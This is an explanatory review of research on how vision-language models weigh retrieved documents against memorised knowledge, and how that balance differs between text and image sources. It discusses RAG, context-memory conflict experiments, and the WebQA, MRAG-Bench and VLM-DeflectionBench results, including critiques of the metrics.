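# How much vision-language models rely on retrieved documents and how much on memory, and how this differs between text and images

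## How a model with retrieval answers, and where images enter

A vision-language model (VLM), which some papers call a multimodal large language model, is a language model that takes images as well as text as input and answers in text. It can draw on two sources to answer a factual question. The first is its parametric knowledge, or memory, which is what it learned in training and holds in its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The second is the retrieved context, which is the documents that a search step places in the input with the question. Fetching documents first and then answering is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG).

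Developers add the search step largely because a model's memory goes out of date. *Memory vs. Context* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) gives a recent example. Argentina's men were football world champions from 2022 until Spain beat them in the 2026 final, so a model trained before the final holds an outdated fact. A match report in the prompt supplies the new one, but the model may still answer from memory.

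### From a question to an answer

Suppose a user asks in which city the Eiffel Tower stands. A retriever turns the question into a vector, compares it with a stored vector for every document in a collection, and returns the closest matches. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, the paper that gave RAG its name, used Wikipedia cut into 21 million passages of 100 words. Their retriever scored a passage $z$ for a question $x$ by

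$$p(z \mid x) \propto \exp\big(\mathbf{d}(z)^\top \mathbf{q}(x)\big),$$

where $\mathbf{q}$ and $\mathbf{d}$ are neural networks that turn questions and passages into vectors. A second network, the generator, then read the question joined end to end with a passage. In one version of the system, the probability of an answer $y$ was a weighted sum over the best few passages:

$$p(y \mid x) \approx \sum_{z \,\in\, \text{top-}k} p(z \mid x)\; p(y \mid x, z).$$

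Many later systems drop the sum and simply paste all the retrieved documents into one prompt.

A gold document is one that a dataset's makers have labelled as supporting the right answer, and a distractor is a document in the prompt that doesn't support it. Researchers often compare ordinary retrieval with two artificial extremes. In the closed-book condition the model gets no documents, and in the oracle condition it gets the gold documents directly.

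A language model processes its input as tokens, which for text are words or pieces of words, each converted into a vector. In most VLMs, a separate network called a vision encoder converts images. Google's open-weight Gemma 3 is typical. Its encoder accepts only images of 896 by 896 pixels, according to the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025). *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes the remaining steps. The encoder divides the image into a 64-by-64 grid of 4,096 patches. Averaging neighbouring patches reduces the grid to 16 by 16, or 256 visual tokens. A linear projection then gives each token the same width as the language model's vectors (2,560 numbers in the 4-billion-parameter version, as *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports), and the tokens join the words in the prompt. A photo of the Eiffel Tower therefore takes up 256 positions,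 while its name takes up only a few, and the visual tokens don't include the name as text.

This design is no longer the only one. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes encoders with caps ranging from 70 to 1,120 tokens per image. It also describes a 12-billion-parameter model with no vision encoder, in which one matrix multiplication projects raw pixel patches directly into the language model. It is an open question whether findings about memory and context from models with encoders also apply to models without them.

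Finally, the model writes its answer one token at a time, and every token depends on both the prompt and the weights. Their relative influence can shift within a sentence. When Lewis and colleagues' system wrote the title *The Sun Also Rises*, one retrieved passage dominated at the word "Sun", and after that no passage mattered much more than another. Given "The Sun", their generator completed the title without any retrieval.

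### Three places for a picture

A picture can enter this process at different points, and researchers who all set out to compare text with images often vary different ones.

An image can be part of the question. For example, a user uploads a photo of the Eiffel Tower and asks which city the building is in, while the search step supplies ordinary text. The model has to recognise the tower before it can use either its memory or the document. *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress* (Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick, 2026) studies this case. Its prompts start with a written statement such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in Tokyo", followed by the tower's name or photo, and then the question. The written statement is the same in both conditions.

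The user can also type the question in words and get back a photograph, say of the tower with the Seine and the roofs of Paris around it. The model then has to work out the city from the scene because no sentence states it. The WebQA benchmark has questions that rely on image sources like this, and *Quantifying Memorization and Retriever Performance in Retrieval-Augmented Vision-Language Models* (Carragher, Jha and colleagues, 2025) used it to count correct answers after retrieval failed. Comparing text-answerable questions (those whose supporting source is a passage) with image-answerable ones (those whose source is an image) is difficult because the two kinds also tend to be about different things. For example, a photo is good for finding out what colour the tower is, and a passage for finding out who designed it.

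The third possibility is rendered text, a passage turned into an image of its own words, such as a screenshot of a page that reads "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris". Only the form changes, not the content. Lee, Yoon and Kim (2026), in *Same Semantics, Different Outcome*, give models the same passage in both forms; they point out that earlier studies of conflict mostly used natural images such as scenes and faces. Rendered text is common in practice. *Scaling Beyond Context* (2025), a survey of RAG for documents, reports that most methods for visually rich documents now encode each page as an image, since extracting the text first takes time and works poorly on such pages. However, rendered text can be illegible to the model. Gemma 3 encodes images as a fixed square, which can make text unreadable, so its developers cut large images into crops and encode each one. If a model disregards a rendered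 passage, one possible explanation is that it couldn't read the text, and this needs to be ruled out before concluding that the model relied on memory.

Paraselli and colleagues find that a photo in the question makes most models rely more on memory. Lee and colleagues find that most models follow a passage more often when they receive it as an image. These findings can seem contradictory if the two cases are treated as one, but both can be true because the first comparison changes how the question presents its subject and the second changes how the document looks.

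### Why a right answer does not show its source

If a VLM is given a passage that puts the Eiffel Tower in Paris and answers "Paris", we can't tell whether it used the passage, because almost any current model has this fact in its weights and would have given the same answer without it. If the passage instead puts the tower in Tokyo, the answer "Tokyo" shows that the model followed the passage, and "Paris" shows that it relied on memory. This is a context-memory conflict, in which the retrieved context supports one answer and the model's parametric knowledge, stored in its weights, supports another. The model's parametric answer is the one it gives without any context.

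A correct answer after a failed search is stronger evidence of memory. On Natural Questions, a set of real user queries, Lewis and colleagues' system correctly answered 11.8% of the questions for which no retrieved document contained the answer. Memory is the likely source, but as they note, a document can hold clues to an answer without containing it.

Asking the model to cite its documents doesn't solve the problem either. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) give the example of a model asked for Germany's capital. It could read "Berlin" in a document and cite that document, or recall "Berlin" from memory and then find a matching document to cite. The answer and citation would be the same. They call the second case post-rationalization. To test for it, they took short phrases that Command R+, a text model trained for RAG, had backed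 with citations, pasted each phrase into a different document, and ran the question again. The model cited the altered document in 12% of cases when that document was chosen at random, and in 57% when it was one the model had earlier judged relevant but not cited. This is good evidence that a model can cite a document because it contains matching words, but weaker evidence that the answers came from memory, because the document that originally supported the phrase could still be in the prompt.

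The difference also matters outside the laboratory. In *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts*, Liu, Ning and colleagues (2024) had annotators read up to ten Google results for each of about 1,500 unambiguous questions. For roughly a quarter of the questions, different results supported different answers. If a model's prompt includes those results, at least one will contradict whatever answer the model remembers.

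### Faithfulness and accuracy

An answer is faithful to the retrieved context to the extent that it follows from that context and changes with it. An answer is accurate if it agrees with the facts. A model that answers "Tokyo" when given the Tokyo passage is faithful but wrong, while one that answers "Paris" is accurate but unfaithful. When given the Paris passage, a model that answers "Paris" is accurate, but we can't tell whether it is faithful without altering the passage and seeing whether the answer changes.

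The words "changes with" matter here because other authors use the term more loosely. Wallat and colleagues observe that earlier work often called an answer faithful if the cited document merely supported it. Their own definition, which concerns citations, also requires the document to have had an effect on the statement. One of their tests is to alter the relevant information in the document and see whether the statement changes. They note that the model may instead reach the same statement by another route, such as its memory. This possibility limits what a conflict experiment can prove, because a model might take "Paris" from a true passage and yet answer from memory when the passage says "Tokyo". The experiment measures what the model does under conflict, so applying the result to the ordinary case, in which passage and memory agree, requires a further assumption.

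More faithfulness to the context isn't always better. Fouilhé and colleagues want a model to follow the context when it reports the new world champions, but to rely on memory when someone has planted a falsehood in the prompt. We therefore can't judge a model by how often it follows the context without knowing which documents were true.

### What the text-only studies supplied

Most of the methods for studying VLMs come from earlier work on text. The basic tool is entity substitution, which Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, turned into an automatic procedure. They start from a question, its answer and a passage containing the answer, and replace every mention of the answer with another entity, usually of the same type. A passage about the United States declaring war on Germany in 1917 now has it declaring war on Taiwan.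 They keep only the questions that the model answered correctly with the original passage. If $p_o$ is the share of cases in which the model still returns the original answer, and $p_s$ the share in which it returns the substitute, the memorization ratio is

$$M_R = \frac{p_o}{p_o + p_s}.$$

The models were versions of the text model T5, fine-tuned for question answering. One trained on Natural Questions returned the original answer up to 20% of the time, and one trained on a news dataset up to 75%. The models often gave a third answer, which $M_R$ leaves out, so a low $M_R$ doesn't by itself mean that a model follows the passage. On questions whose answers had occurred in training, $M_R$ rose from under 15% to 50% or more as model size increased from 60 million to 11 billion parameters. Models trained with less relevant passages ignored passages more, and adding substituted passages to the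 training data cut $M_R$ on Natural Questions' training set from 29.5% to 2.6%.

Swapping words produces odd passages. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, show one in which London is the capital of the USA and has the Washington Monument. ChatGPT answered "Washington D.C.", which is hard to call stubborn when the passage is so incoherent. In their alternative method, the model first answers a question without retrieved documents and writes out background that supports its answer. ChatGPT then writes a fluent passage supporting a different answer. Automatic checks discard cases where a passage fails to support its answer or where the model's own answer is inconsistent. They keep cases where the model's memory is wrong, because false beliefs are stored in the weights just as true ones are.

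The eight models mostly stopped keeping to memory when the counter-evidence was fluent. With two such passages as the only evidence, they kept to memory in 2% to 16% of cases on PopQA, a set of questions about entities. They relied on memory more when a passage that agreed with it was added. GPT-4's memorization ratio was 65% with one passage on each side, and still 50% with two passages against memory and one supporting it. The order of the passages also mattered, and for some models it mattered a lot. Llama2-7B's ratio went from 33% to 83% depending on whether the passage that agreed with its memory came first or last. The percentages are dated because the models are from 2023, but the result explains why later researchers care about how a false document reads and what else is in the prompt.

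Fouilhé and colleagues extend the text-only evidence to 2026 with tests of 31 open-weight models of up to 32 billion parameters. Their basic prompt states that the capital of Poland is London and then asks for the capital of Poland. Larger models returned the memorised answer more often, though the strength of the trend varied by family. In 17 of the 31 models, memorised answers were also more common for countries that people write about more. Further training after the initial stage had no consistent effect. It lowered the rate of memorised answers by 13 percentage points on average in the Qwen3 family and raised it by 21 in the instruction-tuned Ministral-3 models. All 31 models gave the context's answer more often when a coherent passage replaced the bare false statement.

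They also found that some small models almost never gave the memorised answer to questions about who wrote a book, but tests without any conflict showed that these models did not know the answers. Paraselli and colleagues avoid mistaking this lack of knowledge for faithfulness by keeping only cases in which the VLM can identify the entity and recall the fact.

A prompt's wording can strongly affect how often a model answers from memory, which complicates comparisons between text and images. Qwen3-14B gave the memorised capital 0% of the time under the standard question format, but 95% of the time when the prompt ended with "Of course, the capital of [country] is". The prompts were raw text without the usual chat formatting, which may exaggerate the difference, and "of course" makes the familiar answer more likely. Still, replacing an entity's name with a photo can easily change the wording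 too, for example from "the Eiffel Tower" to "this building". A comparison therefore has to separate the effect of the image from that of the phrasing. Paraselli and colleagues do this with a single template in which only the slot for the entity changes.

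## Right answers after failed retrieval: text questions and image questions in WebQA

When Lewis and colleagues' system answered correctly after a failed search, it had probably relied on memory. Carragher and colleagues used the same idea to measure memorization in VLMs. The first version of their paper, from February 2025, covered only questions about images. The revised version, *Quantifying Memorization and Parametric Response Rates in Retrieval-Augmented Vision-Language Models* (2025), presented at a workshop that August, added text questions. In many cases, models were twice as likely to answer correctly without the right source when that source was an image rather than text.

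### The benchmark and the systems

*WebQA* (Chang, Narang and colleagues, 2022) is a benchmark that imitates the way people use the web. A system receives a question, chooses sources from a set of candidates, and writes an answer. Labels mark which candidates are gold sources. Carragher and colleagues used 12,027 questions that need one image, 9,438 that need two, and 20,267 that need only text. They chose WebQA because they needed the labels to tell whether a search failed.

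Each tested system pairs a retriever with a model that answers. Three of the retrievers compare vectors, as in Lewis and colleagues' system. They are CLIP, a network that maps images and text into the same vector space; a version of CLIP further trained on WebQA; and UniVL-DR, which was designed for collections that mix text and images. For an image question, the retriever gives the model the two best-matching images and their captions, so the model receives some retrieved text even then.

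OpenAI's GPT-4o served as a fourth retriever. Its prompt contained the candidates and an instruction to answer in one word and then list the sources it had used. Two artificial retrievers, the oracle and a random retriever that always returns distractors, set the upper and lower limits of retrieval performance.

Two of the four main answering models, GPT-4o and Alibaba's Qwen2, had no special preparation. The third was a copy of Qwen2 that had been fine-tuned, or trained further, on WebQA questions. The fourth, MH-VoLTA, is a small network of about 100 million parameters that Carragher and colleagues built for the purpose and also trained on WebQA. It encodes each image together with the question, joins the two results, and picks one keyword from a fixed list, so it can't write a sentence or decline to answer.

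The scoring method reduces each answer to keywords from a list for that type of question (yes/no, colour, shape or number). An answer is right if it contains every keyword in the expected answer, so "The roof is red" is right when the expected keyword is "red". The formula as written doesn't penalise extra keywords, so "red or green" would also be marked right.

### Three measures

The Unsupported Correctness Rate (UCR) is the probability that model $M$ answers correctly given that retriever $R$ found no gold source:

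$$\mathrm{UCR}(R, M) = P(\text{correct} \mid \text{retrieval failed}).$$

When GPT-4o chose its own sources, it missed the gold sources on 401 questions and still answered 104 of those correctly, which gives a UCR of 0.26. When it chose the right sources, its accuracy was 59%. A question that needs two images counts as a retrieval failure only if the retriever found neither of them.

The Parametric Proxy Rate (PPR) belongs to the answering model alone. It compares the model's accuracy with random sources to its accuracy with gold ones:

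$$\mathrm{PPR}(M) = \frac{\mathrm{Acc}_M(\text{random})}{\mathrm{Acc}_M(\text{oracle})}.$$

A model's PPR is near 0 if it can answer only by reading the gold source, and 1 if it does equally well with irrelevant pictures. MH-VoLTA was right 59.5% of the time with random sources and 72% with gold ones, which gives a PPR of about 0.83 (0.595/0.72). Carragher and colleagues report 0.82, and rounding explains the difference.

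Retriever Potential Attainment (RPA) places a real retriever between the same two limits:

$$\mathrm{RPA}(R, M) = \frac{\mathrm{Acc}_M(R) - \mathrm{Acc}_M(\text{random})}{\mathrm{Acc}_M(\text{oracle}) - \mathrm{Acc}_M(\text{random})}.$$

Suppose a model scores 20% with random sources, 60% with gold sources and 50% with a particular retriever. The retriever improves the score by 30 of a possible 40 points, so the RPA is 0.75. GPT-4o had the highest RPA scores of the models tested, while the fine-tuned models gained less from better retrieval.

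The table below gives the image-question results. The gold-source accuracies marked "about" come from dividing the random-source accuracy by the published PPR.

| Model | Trained on WebQA | Accuracy, random sources | Accuracy, gold sources | PPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | no | 0.174 | about 0.54 | 0.32 |
| Qwen2 | no | 0.260 | about 0.49 | 0.53 |
| Qwen2, fine-tuned | yes | 0.449 | about 0.58 | 0.77 |
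| MH-VoLTA | yes | 0.595 | 0.72 | 0.82 |

Carragher and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning makes models more accurate but also more reliant on memory. On WebQA's test set, fine-tuning raised Qwen2's accuracy from 52% to 70%. But GPT-4o reached 77% on the same set without fine-tuning, so a model can do well on this benchmark without a high PPR.

The questions MH-VoLTA got right with random images may not be the same ones it got right with gold images, so its ratio of 0.82 can't be read as the share of its right answers that came from memory. The share of its right answers with gold images that stayed right with random ones could be anywhere from 44%, if the two sets overlap as little as possible, to 83%, if they overlap as much as possible. We would need the results for each question to find the true figure.

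### The gap between text and images

The August version applies the same measures to text questions. With UniVL-DR as retriever, Qwen2 without fine-tuning had a UCR of 0.44 on image questions and 0.22 on text questions. The fine-tuned Qwen2 had a PPR of 0.77 on image questions and 0.40 on text questions. Carragher and colleagues found higher scores on image questions for every model, retriever and measure they tried.

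The paper's abstract gives the gap as 15–25%. These must be percentage points, since 0.44 is 22 points above 0.22 but 100% higher in relative terms. The range appears to describe UCR, because the PPR gap for the fine-tuned Qwen2 is 37 points, well above it.

They also report that fine-tuning raised UCR by about 10% on text questions and about 20% on image questions. The published figures for image questions show a rise of 19 points with random sources but only 8 with UniVL-DR, so the effect of fine-tuning on unsupported answers depends heavily on which wrong documents the model receives.

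The gap between text and image questions could come from the questions themselves, because the two sets in WebQA were never matched. They differ in subject, in the kind of answer they need and in how easily a retriever finds the source, and any of these differences could produce a gap. Chang and colleagues describe the text-only questions as a secondary task, included to make sure that progress on images didn't weaken language understanding. Carragher and colleagues lean towards an explanation of the gap based on memory, of the kind that VLMs may remember more from pictures than from passages, or may fall back on memory more readily when the evidence is visual. They call for tests on other datasets.

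The last of these affects UCR directly, because UCR counts only the questions on which retrieval failed. In a search of the full collection, Chang and colleagues found that CLIP's top 2,000 candidates had a recall of 91% for image questions and 64% for text questions. At those rates, retrieval would fail on about 9% of image questions and 36% of text questions, and there is no reason to expect these two groups to be equally hard. Carragher and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem across types of image question and say that UCR needs to be broken down by type, with confidence intervals.

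### Distractors that contain the answer

UCR counts any answer given without a gold source as unsupported, even though Carragher and colleagues' own results show that other sources often help.

The better the retriever, the more often Qwen2 correctly answered the image questions on which that retriever had failed. Its UCR was 0.26 with random sources, 0.33 with CLIP, 0.42 with the fine-tuned CLIP and 0.44 with UniVL-DR. GPT-4o's UCR rose even more, from 0.17 with random sources to 0.42 with UniVL-DR. A model's memory is the same whichever retriever supplies its documents, so if UCR measured memory alone, it should stay roughly constant as the retriever changes.

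Carragher and colleagues attribute this to errors in the labels, and concede that distractors often contain enough for the model to answer. For example, a question might ask about the colour of a town hall's roof, with one particular photo of the building as the gold source. Another photo of it would answer just as well, but WebQA may label that photo a distractor. A good retriever returns many such distractors, while a random one returns almost none. Each retriever also fails on different questions, so the changing pool of questions may also play a part.

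Qwen2's accuracy is 18 points higher with UniVL-DR than with random sources, a difference almost as large as the 22-point gap between image and text questions with UniVL-DR. So near misses could account for much of the gap if they help more with images than with text. This is plausible because a second photo of a building usually shows its colour, shape and number of towers, whereas a second passage about the building may well leave out the date the question asks for. But the published figures aren't enough to confirm this, because they don't include Qwen2's accuracy on text questions with random sources.

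The UCR of 0.26 for GPT-4o as its own retriever has another problem. GPT-4o picked its sources from candidates in its prompt, and it picked gold ones often enough that they must have been among those candidates. It could therefore still read the gold image when it failed to list it. If the scored answers came from the same responses as the lists, GPT-4o may have produced some of the 104 "unsupported" answers by reading the right image and citing the wrong one. Wallat and colleagues' work on citations in text gives good reason to expect mismatches between what a model cites and what it used.

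A gold image can also support an answer without being necessary for it. *Modality Relevance is not Modality Utility*, an analysis of a different benchmark, MultiModalQA, found that whether images are relevant to a question only weakly predicts whether a model needs them to answer it. If a caption or passage in the prompt is enough, a right answer without the gold image is again not evidence that the model used memory.

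PPR has other weaknesses, but it avoids most of these problems because it uses random distractors, which Carragher and colleagues say provide no useful information. Near misses are therefore unlikely to explain the gap in PPR.

### Guessing from a short list

The appendix to the February version lists 7,320 yes/no image questions, 2,118 about numbers, 1,830 about colours and 565 about shapes. These 11,833 questions are a little over half of the image questions in the dataset, and 62% of the 11,833 have only two possible answers. The colour list has 36 entries, but the answers presumably cluster on a few common colours.

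A model can answer many such questions correctly by guessing, even without relevant memory or documents. If "yes" and "no" are equally common, a model that guessed at random on the yes/no questions and got all the others wrong would have an accuracy of 31%. Both UCR and PPR would count those correct guesses as signs of memory.

We can make a rough correction, which is not part of Carragher and colleagues' analysis. Suppose a model knows or can read the answer to a share $k$ of the questions and guesses on the rest, with a success rate of $g$. Its accuracy is then

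$$a = k + (1-k)\,g, \qquad \text{so} \qquad k = \frac{a-g}{1-g}.$$

Replacing the two accuracies in PPR with the corresponding values of $k$ gives

$$\mathrm{PPR}_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{\mathrm{Acc}(\text{random}) - g}{\mathrm{Acc}(\text{oracle}) - g}.$$

If the model guesses at random on the yes/no questions and gets the others wrong, $g$ is 0.31. If it instead guesses a quarter of the others correctly, perhaps by answering "white" or "two", $g$ is 0.40.

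| Model | Published PPR | Corrected, $g = 0.31$ | Corrected, $g = 0.40$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MH-VoLTA | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Qwen2, fine-tuned | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.25 |

The correction assumes that the test questions have the same mix of types as the appendix, and the quarter is arbitrary. Still, it shows that the measure is fragile, since the two fine-tuned models look almost the same in the published figures but differ widely after a modest allowance for guessing. MH-VoLTA's ratio stays fairly high under both assumptions, so it must be using some information from the question or its captions rather than only guessing.

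The same correction, with $g = 0.31$, lowers Qwen2's UCR on image questions from 0.44 to 0.19, slightly below its uncorrected 0.22 on text questions. This probably corrects too much, because Qwen2 got only 26% right with random images and so can't have been guessing on every question. The comparison also assumes that guessing adds nothing on the text questions, which is reasonable if those mostly ask for names, dates and descriptions. Still, it shows that a gap of about 20 points could arise without any difference in memory.

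Chang and colleagues tried to make WebQA's answers hard to guess. According to their supplement, the training answers to image questions contain more than 5,000 keywords, but these cover only about 70% of the keywords in the test answers. The full-sentence answers are almost all unique. Chang and colleagues concluded that a system that picks its answer from a fixed list would be at a serious disadvantage. Scoring by short keyword lists removes much of that disadvantage, and MH-VoLTA, which picks from a fixed list, had the highest accuracy on image questions in Carragher and colleagues' validation set.

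Another result from the February appendix supports the same conclusion. GPT-3.5, a text-only model, received the captions of the gold images but not the images. It answered 41% of the one-image questions and 45% of the two-image questions correctly. BLIP-2 and GIT, two older models that did process the images, scored between 35% and 44%. So a model can answer a large share of these questions correctly from the wording of the question, the caption and general knowledge. *Seeing Is Not Reasoning* found a similar pattern when it tested eight openly released VLMs on nine visual question-answering benchmarks. In roughly a third of the model-benchmark pairings, the model did as well or better when a short caption replaced the image.

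PPR also depends on how accurately a model reads images. The denominator is accuracy with the gold source, so a model that misreads gold images will have a low denominator and a high ratio. For example, a model might get 30% right with random sources for both text and images. If it gets 75% right with gold passages but only 40% right with gold images, because it miscounts windows or confuses shades of blue, its PPR is 0.40 for text and 0.75 for images, even though its memory contributed the same amount in each case. The fine-tuned Qwen2's actual ratios are similar, at 0.40 and 0.77, and its accuracy with gold images was only about 58%. We would need the numerator and denominator for text questions separately to choose between the two explanations.

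### Why GPT-4o scored so low with random pictures

GPT-4o has the lowest PPR, which Carragher and colleagues interpret as the least reliance on memory. But with random sources, it answered only 17.4% of questions correctly. Even if all of those were yes/no questions, it would have got only 28% of the yes/no questions right, assuming the same mix of question types as in the appendix. Guessing "yes" or "no" at random would get about half of them right.

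The most natural explanation is that GPT-4o often declined to answer. "Unknown" is a sensible reply to a question about a town hall when the photo provided shows a beetle, but the scoring rule counts it as wrong. If GPT-4o declined to answer somewhat under half of the yes/no questions and got half of the rest right, it would score about 28%. In that case, its low PPR is weak evidence of how much it has memorized, because a model can have an answer in memory and still reply "unknown" when the sources don't support that answer.

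The random picture could also have misled the model. If the picture shows a different building with a green roof, a model that answers from the picture will say "green". On yes/no questions, the model may answer "no" whenever the picture doesn't show the thing in question, which lowers its score if "yes" is the more common right answer. In both cases the model would be relying on context, but not in a useful way.

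A refusal, a misreading and a failure of memory all count as zero in PPR, but they have very different implications for a person who depends on the system. VLM-DeflectionBench, a 2026 benchmark, addresses part of this problem. According to *Benchmarking Deflection And Hallucination In Large Vision-language Models*, its 2,775 examples were filtered to keep only questions that depend on retrieval, and its four test scenarios separate memorization from robustness to poor retrieval. To distinguish these failures in the WebQA results, a reader would have to sort GPT-4o's wrong answers by hand.

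### What fine-tuning taught

Fine-tuning on WebQA raised Qwen2's accuracy by 19 points with random sources, from 26% to 45%, but by only about 9 points with gold sources. Carragher and colleagues describe this larger gain with useless documents as a stronger "parametric effect", their term for a preference for memory over the input. The gain must come from the changed weights, since nothing else changed, but the model could have learned at least three different things that would produce it.

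The model may have learned facts from the training questions, such as what particular buildings, animals and paintings look like, if the test questions covered the same ones. Qwen2's original training data may also have included WebQA. Carragher and colleagues raise this possibility and note that their measures might then partly reflect verbatim memorization of the dataset's answers.

The model may instead have learned which answers are common. After thousands of examples, it can learn that a certain phrasing usually goes with "no", or that the answer to questions about the number of towers is usually "two". This is parametric knowledge in the broad sense, but it isn't knowledge about the thing in the question. A model that has it will do better than chance even when given an irrelevant image, such as one of a beetle, but will be confidently wrong about any town hall that doesn't fit the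 pattern.

The third possible explanation is that WebQA's training answers may have taught Qwen2 to commit to an answer. Before fine-tuning, it scored below the coin-flip level with random sources, which suggests that it often refused or gave replies without any of the listed keywords. If refusals on yes/no questions became guesses, accuracy with random sources would rise by many points even if the model learned no new facts or statistics. This would also explain why the gain with gold sources was smaller, because a model given the right image is less likely to refuse.

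The first explanation looks weakest for MH-VoLTA. It is a very small model by current standards, with about 10 million trainable parameters, and it trained for 80 rounds on questions with a narrow range of answers. It has to choose a keyword whatever the image shows. Most of its 59.5% seems more likely to come from learned answer frequencies, captions and general associations, such as fire engines being red, than from stored facts about thousands of particular objects.

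Two tests would help separate these explanations. The first is to replace the name in each question with a made-up one of the same kind. Accuracy would fall if the model had been recalling facts about the named thing, but not if it had been relying on answer frequencies. The second is to score a baseline that always gives the most common answer for each type of question, which would show how much accuracy requires no knowledge of the entity. Both tests would take little work and would make the image figures much easier to interpret.

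### What this implies about faithfulness

Even a perfect measure of right answers after failed retrieval would not show whether a model is faithful to its sources. In WebQA the gold source and a correct memory agree, so a high PPR shows that a model can often answer without the source, but not whether it would follow a source that contradicted its memory, such as a new photo of a repainted roof.

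Carragher and colleagues recognize that a direct test has to change the source so that the remembered answer becomes wrong. The same four researchers and Nikitha Rao did this for images in *SegSub* (Carragher, Rao and colleagues, 2025), where a model has to follow an edited picture rather than what it may have learned about the original. Carragher and colleagues defend the proxies, UCR and PPR, because they apply to both text and images, whereas image editing doesn't work on text sources. But using the same formula for both doesn't make the questions comparable. A fair comparison needs the same fact in both conditions and a check that the model knows it, as in Paraselli and colleagues' conflicts over named and pictured entities.

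## Answers with and without retrieved documents

The WebQA measures are based on correct answers after failed retrieval. More commonly, researchers give a model the same questions several times and change only the documents. Besides the closed-book and oracle conditions, they can include realistic retrieval, where the model gets both gold documents and distractors, and misleading retrieval, where it gets only distractors. They use the change in accuracy to infer how much the model relies on documents.

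If $A_0$ is the closed-book accuracy and $A_d$ the accuracy with documents, the gain is $G = A_d - A_0$. A gain of 5 points means more for a model that started at 90% than for one that started at 40%, so it helps to divide by the accuracy that was missing:

$$R = \frac{A_d - A_0}{1 - A_0}.$$

$R$ is 1 if the documents bring the model to a perfect score, 0 if accuracy stays the same, and negative if it falls.

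### Pictures as evidence in MRAG-Bench

*MRAG-Bench* (Hu, Gu et al., 2024) applies this design with images as the retrieved documents. Each of its 1,353 multiple-choice questions comes with a photo whose subject is hard to recognise, such as a car seen from above or a flower cropped to a quarter of the picture. The gold documents are clearer photos of the same kind of thing.

GPT-4o answered 68.68% of the questions correctly without documents and 74.50% with gold images. This is a gain of 5.82 points out of a possible 31.32, so $R$ is about 0.19, meaning the gold images reduced its number of errors by about 19%. With images chosen by a retriever, the gain was only 0.28 points.

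A small gain like this can mean that the model already knew most of what the documents offered, or that it didn't use them. Hu and colleagues favour the second explanation, because their human participants improved from 38.47% to 71.63% with the same gold images, an $R$ of 0.54. But with the images, people and GPT-4o scored within three points of each other. The remaining questions may have been hard for both, in which case GPT-4o gained less mainly because it started with more knowledge.

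The paper's abstract reports that all the models gained more from images than from text. The published comparison with text covers two of the fourteen, with these accuracies in percent:

| Model | No documents | Gold text | Gold images | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave | 43.46 | 41.09 | 52.99 | 47.82 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 57.21 | 58.98 | 62.85 | 65.11 |

The choice of questions favours this result, because Hu and colleagues deliberately looked for cases where a picture helps more than text. A front view of each candidate may be enough to identify the car in a photo, while an encyclopedia article about the car may barely describe its shape. So the table shows that models can use pictures to recognise things, but not whether they generally rely more on retrieved pictures than on retrieved text.

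### Recognising something and knowing about it

When a question includes a photo, a model without documents can fail because it doesn't recognise what the photo shows or because it doesn't know the fact. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) separated these causes in *Beyond Entity Recognition* using VC-VQA, a benchmark of 30,000 questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most accurate of the 21 models without documents, at 57.1%, and accuracy exceeded 90% with gold evidence. A rise from 57.1% to 90% cuts the error rate by 77%.

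Giving the models only the names of the people or things in the user's photo raised accuracy by about 39 points on questions that combine the photo with written facts, such as the birthplace of the man in the grey suit. The models had many of these facts in memory but couldn't get to them from the picture. On questions whose evidence was another image, such as what someone wore at a particular event, the names added only about 1 point.

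Ma and colleagues conclude that models can recall written knowledge once they know the entity, but have trouble acquiring fine visual detail. This seems to conflict with the WebQA results, in which correct answers without the source were more common for image questions. However, closed-book accuracy on VC-VQA's image-evidence questions was also fairly high, and it varied little between models. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open-weight model, scored 52.0%, and GPT-5.4 scored 56.6%. Larger models usually store more knowledge, so clues in the user's photo or easily guessed answers may explain much of this accuracy.

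### Questions that need retrieval

A strong model can answer two thirds of MRAG-Bench from memory, which leaves little room for a large gain from documents. *Benchmarking Deflection And Hallucination In Large Vision-language Models* removed such questions when building VLM-DeflectionBench. It tested four open-weight models without documents on candidate questions from six datasets, including WebQA and MRAG-Bench, and kept only the questions that all four answered wrongly. It then dropped any question that all four still got wrong with gold documents. It also deleted any distractor that let even one model answer correctly, which reduces the number of distractors that contain the answer, a problem that affected the WebQA results. About 5% of the candidate questions remained.

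The models were instructed to rely only on the supplied evidence. GPT-4o then classified each reply as right, wrong or declining to answer. The table gives percentages for four of the tested models. Conditions with distractors used two per question.

| Model | Right, no documents | Right, gold only | Right, gold and distractors | Right, distractors only | Declined, distractors only | Wrong, distractors only |
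|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 23.7 | 73.1 | 59.5 | 4.1 | 61.2 | 34.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27.0 | 59.8 | 51.0 | 1.7 | 76.1 | 22.2 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 6.7 | 49.1 | 32.1 | 0.7 | 88.3 | 11.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 3.2 | 61.0 | 45.2 | 2.4 | 13.7 | 83.9 |

Qwen2.5-VL-32B was one of the four models used to filter the questions, which is why its closed-book score is near zero. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro still answered about a quarter of the questions from memory. The developers suspect that the source datasets were in these two models' training data, but the models may also just have learned more facts than the four used as filters.

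GPT-5's accuracy fell from 23.7% with no documents to 4.1% with only distractors, and Gemini's fell from 27.0% to 1.7%. The facts were still in the weights, but both models declined to answer far more often in that case, following the prompt's instructions. GPT-4o may also have declined more often when given random pictures in WebQA.

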